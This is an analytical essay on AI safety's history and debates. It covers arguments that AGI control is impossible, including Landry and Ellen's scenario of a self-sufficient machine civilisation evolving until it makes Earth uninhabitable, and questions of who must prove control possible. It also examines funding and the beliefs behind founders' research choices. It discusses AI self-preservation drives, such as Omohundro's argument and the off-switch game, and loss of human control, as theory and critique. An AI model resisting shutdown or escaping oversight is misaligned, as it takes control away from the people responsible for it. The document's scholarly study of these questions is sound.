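Alfonseca and colleagues are more cautious in their discussion than in their title. They note that people run billions of programs without proof of safety and are confident, for practical purposes, that nothing terrible will happen. They doubt that people could be as confident about a superintelligence, but accept that computability theory cannot settle the question.

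### Landry and Ellen's argument from evolution

Forrest Landry, a philosopher and systems theorist, has a quite different argument. Remmelt Ellen, whom Landry mentored, published an accessible version on LessWrong in June 2023. It is about what would happen to a machine civilisation over decades or centuries:

1. **The machinery is self-sufficient.** It learns, and it makes and replaces its own parts without human help. It therefore includes mines and chip factories as well as software.
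2. **Its parts vary.** Hardware wears out, replacements are never perfect copies, and learning changes the code.
3. **Some variants spread.** If a part affects its surroundings in a way that helps it survive or helps people or machines copy it, it becomes more common. Nobody has to intend this. A parasite called *Toxoplasma* makes infected rats like the smell of cat urine, so that cats eat them and the parasite can reproduce.
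4. **Machines and people need different conditions.** Making silicon chips takes temperatures above 1,400°C, and computers run best when very cold. People need something close to room temperature.
5. **Error correction can't keep up.** To control its effects, the machinery must detect them, predict where they will lead, compare this with what it wants, and correct any difference. It can do so for only a tiny share of its effects, while selection acts on all of them.
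6. **People die out.** The machinery gradually changes the planet to suit itself. Landry estimates that this would take less than 500 years.

Ellen calls this process "substrate-needs convergence", where "substrate" means the material something is made of. The most original and valuable point in Landry and Ellen's argument is that even an AGI that starts out friendly might eventually make the Earth uninhabitable. The argument raises this possibility because, unlike Omohundro's argument about drives, it doesn't start from the AI's goals.

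The first premise covers only self-sufficient systems, a narrower category than what most people mean by AGI. A system that does every office job but needs people to run its power stations is not self-sufficient. People could therefore avoid the danger by keeping jobs like running power stations for themselves, though they may not if machines do them more cheaply.

Most of the argument depends on the fifth premise. Selection spreads a harmful trait only if correction is weaker than the trait's advantage. Suppose one machine part in a million has a harmful quirk that makes it 1 per cent more likely than a normal part to be copied in each round of replacement. After about 1,390 rounds, or 116 years if the rounds are monthly, the harmful parts will be as common as the normal ones. But if inspectors remove 2 per cent of the harmful parts in each round, the quirk will die out.

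Ellen answers that the variants inspection can't detect are the ones that will spread. This is a real problem, which doctors know from drug-resistant bacteria, but a change large enough to kill everyone should eventually be easy to notice. Ellen accepts that machines can measure and locally control temperature and pressure, but thinks they would need countless other conditions that they couldn't control. It isn't clear why an intelligent system would have to track all of these instead of the much smaller number that people need to stay alive.

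### Objections from LessWrong readers

One LessWrong reader pointed out that the machines could live elsewhere in the solar system. Ellen replied that all of them would have to leave, because any that stayed could use the Earth's resources to multiply. The reader gave two examples of restraint: parents toilet-train their children, and India's Hindu majority doesn't eat its cattle. Ellen answered that children depend on their parents, whereas a self-sufficient AGI would not depend on people, and that cattle need almost the same surroundings as humans. He thought restraint among the machines would have to be almost total.

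The same reader proposed using many safeguards, so that control would be lost only if all of them failed at once. If six safeguards each fail one time in 100, independently of each other, all six will fail together one time in a trillion. Ellen replied that this works for aircraft because engineers know what they are guarding against, but a machine that keeps learning will start to work in ways nobody planned for. A new kind of failure might then defeat all six safeguards together. This is a strong objection to fixed safeguards, but the machine could also improve its safeguards as it learns.

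Another reader argued that an aligned superintelligence would understand Landry's argument and prevent the outcome. Ellen doubted that it could, because checking the side effects of every part takes more machinery, which has side effects of its own. Ellen is right that no system can monitor itself completely. But animals face a similar problem with cancer, in which cells that multiply too fast have an advantage over their neighbours. Bodies often, though not always, suppress such cells for decades without tracking every molecule. This suggests that incomplete control can work for a long time, but it is weaker evidence that it can work forever.

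Some readers thought Ellen had asserted his conclusion instead of proving it. One said he had shown at most that control was impractical, not logically impossible. Ellen replied that impracticality would still be reason enough to restrict AI, and that his critics had to show that a machine could model the forces of selection acting on it. But he had left the formal reasoning out of his essay. He compares safe AGI to a perpetual motion machine, which physicists reject because it would violate the conservation of energy. Neither he nor Landry has identified an equally well-tested law that a safe AGI would break.

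### What "solvable in principle" means

Ellen also questioned the opposite claim. Remmelt Ellen (2025), in *What do you mean with ‘alignment is solvable in principle’?*, complained that researchers usually make this claim in one confident sentence, sometimes with a loose analogy. He had come across three:

- Humans are generally intelligent and can align with one another. This shows that minds can care about people, but no human is far more powerful than everyone else or able to rewrite their own brain.
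- Language models do much of what people want, so AGI could too. But people can still switch these models off.
- Engineers have solved other problems that seemed impossible. They have also failed to solve some, including perpetual motion.

He posted the question on two forums. On LessWrong, *What do you mean with alignment is solvable in principle* drew two main answers. One was that a safe AGI exists in "the space of possible mathematical things", whether or not humans can find it. The other was that people have solved alignment in some possible world. The reader who gave this answer counted any world without a logical contradiction as possible. On this view, alignment could be solvable in principle even if people would have solved it only in a world where Abraham Lincoln was not assassinated.

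On these definitions, the claim is easy to defend. If some series of actions by an AGI would turn out well, there is a program that produces it, since a program can in principle list a response to every situation. But this doesn't help anyone find the program or recognise it. Ellen's definition of an aligned AGI is much stricter. The AGI must keep its probability of causing human extinction below a guaranteed level, even as its parts change over time. A donor deciding whether to fund research needs to know whether people have a reasonable chance of finding a design that is safe enough, which is a standard between these two.

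Yampolskiy collected the founders' statements on whether AGI can be controlled and found mostly personal opinions. Yudkowsky thought the problems examined so far seemed "of limited complexity and non-magical". Russell called solving the safety problem "feasible but not easy". He expected machines to learn human values from the huge record of what people have written and filmed. He also thought companies would have a strong incentive to help, since nobody would buy household robots after one had cooked the family cat. Christiano thought that clean algorithmic problems usually yield a solution or a proof of impossibility within ten years, so early failures are weak evidence that alignment is impossible.

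These are good reasons to try, but Yampolskiy is right that none of them shows that a solution exists. The founders came closest to showing this with Russell's off-switch game, which gave a machine an incentive to let people switch it off, but only under favourable assumptions.

Yudkowsky said a proof of impossibility would have to show either that an AI cannot rewrite itself many times and keep its goals reliably stable, or that nobody can reliably tie the AI's decisions to the results its programmers intended. The halting argument shows neither, because it leaves open whether some particular AI has these properties. Landry and Ellen's argument is closer to the first, but it isn't a proof. Yudkowsky's later pessimism doesn't supply one either, since he said in 2022 that he was not claiming alignment was impossible in principle.

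### Who should have to prove it

Yudkowsky put the burden of proof on people who think Friendly AI is impossible. He argued that their claim covers every mind anyone could design, so one counterexample would refute it. Yampolskiy puts the burden on people who think control is possible, because they are asking everyone else to rely on it.

Each of them is right about a different decision. Yampolskiy's rule is too strict for research, because people usually show that a problem is solvable by solving it. People experimented with flying machines before anyone had proved that powered flight was possible, and a rule against such experiments would have prevented the proof. However, a sensible research programme would also look for limits, since proving that a method cannot work saves years of effort on it.

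Yampolskiy has a much better case on whether to build an AGI. A company should have to show that it can control its next system, just as an aircraft manufacturer must show that its plane is safe, and a flaw in an impossibility proof is no evidence that the company can do so. Yampolskiy supports a pause in developing the most advanced models until somebody solves control, which will become a permanent ban if he is right that control is impossible. People can support the pause without accepting his proof, although the delay would lead to the deaths that Bostrom emphasises.

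### Who paid for the work

In 2023 Ellen suggested that donors who had spent tens of millions of dollars on the assumption that control was possible should spend a few million investigating whether it was impossible. They have spent far less on work that is clearly about impossibility. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $135,000 from Jaan Tallinn for a project called AGI Inherent Non-Safety, which was 0.7 per cent of a $19.01 million round. Only one of the fund's three groups of judges recommended funding it.

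The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) doesn't list that project among the grants in its $34.33 million round. It lists $200,000 for AI Safety Camp, which Ellen helps run, but the camp trains people in many kinds of safety research.

Some of the mathematical work did not depend on AI safety donors. Alfonseca and colleagues thank public funders in Australia, Spain and China. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024), a later paper on related questions, began with discussions at the Perimeter Institute, a Canadian centre for theoretical physics that receives government funding.

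Yampolskiy's 84-page paper came out in the *Journal of Cyber Security and Mobility*, which accepted it 22 days after receiving it. That left reviewers very little time to check arguments from so many fields. Landry and Ellen published mostly online. *Limits to Control*, a LessWrong page about the field they helped to start, lists only ten posts from 2023 to 2025. Ellen's 2023 essay got the highest score from readers' votes, 56 points, while the most recent post got 1. Forum readers debated the essay with him at length, but AI safety's founders did not.

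The subject gained a little standing in 2025. Horizon Omega announced a three-day Limits to Control Workshop in Louisville for that June. The workshop had a grant offer from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but most participants had to pay their own travel costs. Yampolskiy and Landry were on the programme, as was Anders Sandberg, who had worked with Bostrom at the Future of Humanity Institute. Sandberg planned to speak on theoretical limits to control and ask, "Do any of them actually tell us anything?" He was also preparing a paper on the subject with two colleagues.

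More moderate versions of the argument have probably had better prospects. *Why the superintelligent AI agents we are racing to create would absorb power*, an essay on losing control to AI, compares people to the chief executive of a growing company who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the company's speed, and so has about a week to understand and direct each year of its work. Like Vinge's story of the fast-thinking prisoner, this comparison makes control look very fragile but doesn't prove it impossible.

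In its October 2025 statement, the Future of Life Institute demanded scientific consensus before anyone builds a superintelligence. The institute didn't claim that control was impossible, but its demand put the burden of proof on developers, as Yampolskiy wanted.

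## How far the founders' beliefs explain the research and the money

The critics who thought control was impossible got very little money from AI safety donors, which suggests donors paid for research that matched their own beliefs. Most of the founders agreed that control was possible but still chose very different research.

| Case | Is control solvable? | Expected path to AGI | Research chosen | Main money | Position in 2026 |
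|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute, later MIRI | Yes in principle; by 2022, not in time | A few deep insights, then a sudden leap | Friendly AI, then agent foundations | Thiel, Tallinn, cryptocurrency donors | Halt by international agreement |
| Bostrom and FHI | Yes in principle, but difficult | Left open; a sudden leap possible | Concepts, strategy, governance | Oxford Martin School, then Open Philanthropy | FHI closed in 2024; Bostrom wants speed, then a short pause |
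| DeepMind | Yes, with enough time | Systems that learn in simulated worlds | Safety experiments alongside AGI work | Private investors, then Google | Hassabis supports a slowdown |
| Russell and the Future of Life Institute | Yes, "feasible but not easy" | No single path | Machines unsure of human wishes; varied grants | Musk, Open Philanthropy, Buterin | No superintelligence without scientific consensus on control |
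| Tallinn | Uncertain, but worth trying | No single path | Whatever his judges recommend | His own fortune | Funds many safety groups, including MIRI |
| Open Philanthropy | Worth funding, with no promise of success | Specialised tools, later deep learning | University research and OpenAI | Moskovitz and Tuna | Now Coefficient Giving, with more donors |
| OpenAI | Assumed yes | New ideas at first, then scale | RLHF and ways to oversee stronger systems | Musk and other founders, then Microsoft | Altman supports a slowdown |
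| Anthropic | Unknown, possibly no | Larger language models | Tests on leading models | Tallinn and others, then Google and Amazon | Amodei asks for a slowdown |
| Yampolskiy, Landry and Ellen | No | Any self-improving or self-sufficient AGI | Impossibility arguments | Very little | Yampolskiy wants a pause until someone solves control |

Everyone in the table thought AGI could be extremely dangerous. By 2026 most of them also wanted its developers to slow down or stop, although they disagreed about how long for.

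### Theory first or building first

The founders disagreed mainly about whether to understand AGI before building it, as Yudkowsky wanted, or to build it in order to understand it, as Legg and Amodei did. Christiano was in between, since he worked with existing models but opposed scaling them up.

The choice between building systems and waiting for a theory depends largely on whether a weak system's behaviour is good evidence about a strong one. If it is, people who wait are giving up useful evidence; otherwise, people who build are being falsely reassured while bringing the danger closer. Neither side can settle the question in advance, because the decisive test would be to build the strong system.

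Bostrom's and Tegmark's views have since moved in opposite directions. Bostrom now sees more value in safety research on a nearly finished AGI, while Tegmark wants scientists to agree on control before anyone builds a superintelligence.

### What the beliefs explain

MIRI and Open Philanthropy both thought control was solvable in principle, but MIRI studied the mathematics of ideal agents, while Open Philanthropy gave its largest early grant to a company that was building AI. Their shared belief may explain why both supported safety research, but it doesn't explain why they chose different kinds.

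The founders' more specific beliefs explain their research better. Yudkowsky expected a sudden leap and distrusted tests on weak systems, so he chose theory. Christiano and Amodei expected gradual progress from known methods, so they chose experiments. Campos and Schiff describe a similar division in their history of the field, which is based on published sources. They write that in 2015 and 2016 power began to shift from MIRI's circle to a group led by Amodei, Christiano and Karnofsky, who thought the technical problems were less intractable. Their history is more reliable on the broad picture than on details. It dates the founding of Bostrom's institute two years too early and his book one year too early.

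MIRI's move into policy is the best evidence that beliefs mattered. MIRI made the move only after its leaders had lost hope in their research, and it wasn't drawn by funding, because donors were spending very little on stopping AGI.

Tallinn's actions are harder to explain, because no single belief about control predicts them all. He has paid for warnings about AGI, signed a letter asking for a pause and led an investment round for a company that builds the technology. Anthropic is also hard to explain, because it said that safety might prove unsolvable but does much the same work as a company that expected to succeed.

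The inevitability assumption explains why most of the founders did not try to stop AGI, but experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) gave other explanations for the neglect of policy. Three of the 17 said the field had underestimated what public support and legislation could achieve. McLean conducted the interviews between March 2023 and February 2024, choosing experts for seniority and variety but also for how easy they were to reach.

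One of the experts, Jamie Bernardi, blamed mistrust of governments and too little faith that people could coordinate. Another, Holly Elmore, thought researchers unconsciously wanted a technical solution because they enjoyed technical work. Elmore's explanation is hard to test, but it would fit MIRI, where Muehlhauser favoured mathematics partly because it attracted very clever people.

Eric Drexler thinks the field also took the nature of AI for granted. When asked on the Effective Altruism Forum about the field's mistakes, he complained that researchers assume any sufficiently capable problem-solver will resemble an animal. He pointed out that AI systems, unlike animals, didn't evolve through a struggle to survive. This is a fair criticism of some of the stories about AGI, but it doesn't answer Omohundro's argument that a system will try to preserve itself because it has a goal.

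### Prestige and friends

If donors relied on prestige, they would have funded famous institutions whatever those institutions believed. Open Philanthropy's grants from 2015 to 2017 fit this well, since 88 per cent of the money went to OpenAI and university researchers. Richard Ngo also concluded that Open Philanthropy's funding followed prestige. But the grants might have looked much the same if Karnofsky had cared only about deep learning, because the famous institutions employed many of the people who knew most about it.

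Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI make it easier to tell the two explanations apart. In 2017 Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of MIRI's research, but it gave MIRI much more money than before after a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation praised some of that research. This suggests that reputation had some influence of its own.

Personal networks explain the earliest donations better than prestige does. Thiel and Tallinn supported the Singularity Institute when few people of standing did, and Thiel met DeepMind's founders through the same circle. Campos and Schiff add that such networks mattered so much partly because the field had no degrees or established university programmes, so donors had to choose people without the usual evidence of competence. A donor in that position will probably rely on friends or on a reputation earned elsewhere.

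Networks can also bring in people who don't share the founders' beliefs. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues investigated how the AI safety community sustains itself. They analysed its online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions, and concluded that the community's recruitment and research reinforce each other.

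In an interview in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), Ahmed recalled meeting people who wore effective altruism merchandise and told her they liked the community but didn't agree with all the ideas. She also said that some computer science professors had used grants from Sam Bankman-Fried's fund to take time off teaching, without asking about the fund's ideology. These anecdotes don't show how common such cases were. Ahmed's team began its study in 2022, when the field was already large, so the study is better evidence of how the field recruits than of how it chose its direction.

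LessWrong's moderators check every newcomer's first contribution, according to *From Paperclips to Bombs*, a study of how people on the site discuss AI risk. This gives newcomers a reason to fit in. Nearly 64 per cent of members favour consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results, and more than half work in computing. Some of the agreement on the site may therefore reflect who joins and who stays, as well as the quality of the arguments.

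The donors' effect is harder to judge. Open Philanthropy had given $330 million to reduce AI risk by 2023, according to Campos and Schiff, who think the effect is difficult to overstate. But they also report a defence of the OpenAI grant, that OpenAI would otherwise have raised the money from someone else, or raised it slightly earlier. If that is true, the grant explains little about OpenAI's success, though it is still strong evidence of Open Philanthropy's preferences.

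### What deep learning changed

Another possibility is that researchers took up neural networks because the networks worked, regardless of what the researchers had believed before. Christiano's career fits this explanation, since he went from working on MIRI's logic problems to training neural networks within five years.

Evan Hubinger, who once worked at MIRI, defended its early theoretical work to McLean on similar grounds. When MIRI did much of that work, there were no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on. Hubinger thought the best research was now empirical, but that empirical work had looked much less promising three or four years earlier.

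That timing fits poorly with the simplest version of this explanation. Deep learning took off in 2012, but few of the grants that the Future of Life Institute announced in 2015 were mainly about it. Hubinger's dates fit the arrival of large language models better than the rise of deep learning. MIRI is an exception even to this, because it gave up its main research project and turned to politics instead of working on language models.

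Nine of the 17 experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* thought the field had relied too much on abstract arguments, especially Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's. They may have been judging with hindsight, since the interviews took place soon after ChatGPT had made language models famous. McLean invited MIRI staff, who might have defended those arguments, but none were available.

Daniel Filan, another of the experts, doubted that the field was studying the right kind of AI. People had once expected AGI to resemble AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, because it was the exciting breakthrough of the time. He thought the field might be making the same mistake with language models. Seven of the experts expected the first human-level AI to be broadly similar to existing models, while four expected something quite different.

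The success of deep learning is a good reason to study large models, but it doesn't explain why people worried about AGI were among the first to build them. Amodei scaled up GPT-3 before most companies thought such models were worth the cost, so his belief in scaling explains that decision better than pressure to follow the field does.

### Pay and access

Companies could also attract safety researchers with money and access to better models. Campos and Schiff argue that only the largest companies had the data and computers to develop leading models, and that these companies could offer extremely high wages. If pay and access to models determined the field's direction, researchers would join companies, choose work that improved products and avoid opposing their employers.

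RLHF fits the prediction, since it was both safety research and a way to make a better chatbot. The calls for a halt fit too. MIRI and the Future of Life Institute, which have no AI products to sell, asked for one in 2023, while the heads of the leading companies called for a slowdown only in 2026. But people's beliefs may have determined where they worked, rather than the reverse, because those who already thought AGI was too dangerous to build were less likely to join a company building it.

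Access to computing power does less to explain researchers' earliest moves to AI labs. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* notes that less than a decade ago, a university could afford the handful of chips needed to train a language model. In theory, academics could have made the breakthrough that led to OpenAI's first GPT in 2018. Amodei and Christiano had joined OpenAI by early 2017, before access to huge computers was essential. After GPT-3, anyone who wanted to study the most capable models had a much stronger reason to work for a company.

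Pay doesn't explain every career either. Christiano left OpenAI to found a non-profit, and Irving left DeepMind for a government institute. Leike resigned from OpenAI over its treatment of safety but then joined Anthropic, where he could still study leading models.

Three of McLean's experts thought the field was too close to the leading companies. Researchers at those companies may want their employer to reach AGI first, and contracts limit what they can say about the company, in some cases for life. Five thought it was probably bad that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind existed. Filan compared this to people who fear climate change founding the three biggest oil companies. Bernardi was more positive about OpenAI, because ChatGPT had made policymakers pay attention.

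Campos and Schiff warn that friendships with company leaders could also discourage the field's core organisations from funding work that the companies would find hostile. This could explain the lack of money for a halt, but so could the assumption that AGI is inevitable.

### The charge of a shared ideology

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres offer a broader explanation based on beliefs. They use the acronym TESCREAL for a group of movements that includes rationalism, effective altruism, transhumanism (which favours using technology to enhance people) and longtermism (which gives great moral weight to the distant future).

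Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind much of the pursuit of AGI are rooted in twentieth-century eugenics. In their view, racism, ableism and other discriminatory attitudes survive in the movement, and its members use the language of safety to avoid accountability.

Torres, who spent ten years in the movement, told Hendrix that profit was at most half the explanation for the leading AI companies. Torres thought people would almost certainly not be talking about AGI without these ideologies. DeepMind's history supports part of this, since Legg and Hassabis wanted to build AGI when few investors took it seriously.

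Gebru and Torres want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, so that people can develop safety procedures for each. Jenna Burrell, who co-edited the journal issue that published their paper, told Hendrix that a system built only to diagnose disease would be much easier to understand and control than one meant to solve every problem. Drexler had proposed something similar at Bostrom's institute, which suggests that the supposed ideology allowed for disagreement about whether to build a general agent.

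Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, accepts that many people in Silicon Valley share assumptions that outsiders may not notice, such as that human minds aren't unique and that AI is one of the most important technologies for the future. But people with these assumptions can reach opposite conclusions. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delaying it will cause deaths. Brennan argues that the real dispute is about facts, because anyone who expects AI to cause extinction within 30 years has reason to worry, whatever their philosophy.

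Others object to the label itself. One reader of *Skeptical of the TESCREAL acronym?*, a defence of the term on LessWrong, complained that the author gave plenty of sources for the movement's ideas but none for the accusations of racism and eugenics. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, who want a left-wing form of futurism, compared the criticism to a conspiracy theory. Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025) shows them still arguing against the term in November 2025.

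Shared ideas help explain why the founders cared about AGI so early, though they explain Russell's interest less well, because he was already a leading AI researcher when he took up the problem. They don't explain why Yudkowsky chose logic and Legg chose learning systems, since both men came from the same circle. The argument about eugenics, even if it is correct, doesn't help explain the choice between theory and experiments either, because it concerns the values behind AGI.

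### Documents and memories

Some of these claims about motives rest on documents from the time, including Legg's 2011 interview, the transcript of MIRI's 2013 meeting with Karnofsky and Open Philanthropy's explanations of its grants. Altman's 2015 email to Musk is especially useful because he didn't write it for the public. The grant explanations are less revealing because donors publish reasons they are willing to defend.

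Other claims depend on memory, including those in Hassabis's account of his plan for a secluded research centre, Yudkowsky's essays about how he changed his mind, and much of what Ngo wrote about the companies' safety teams. Wei Dai's claim about MIRI's ambitions in 2016 is partly second-hand.

Karnofsky's account of why he changed his mind is easier to check, because his 2012 criticism of the Singularity Institute confirms that he cared about expert support.

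There is much less evidence about what the whole field believes. McLean asked how likely an existential catastrophe was, but not whether control was solvable in principle. All 17 experts interviewed already took the danger seriously, and not every subject came up in every interview, so the numbers can't be used to estimate what share of the field holds a given view.

Even counting safety researchers is difficult. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that defining safety research as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI doesn't fit how researchers and organisations in the field talk about their work. Under that definition, someone studying racial bias in hiring software is a safety researcher, even if they have never thought about controlling an AGI.
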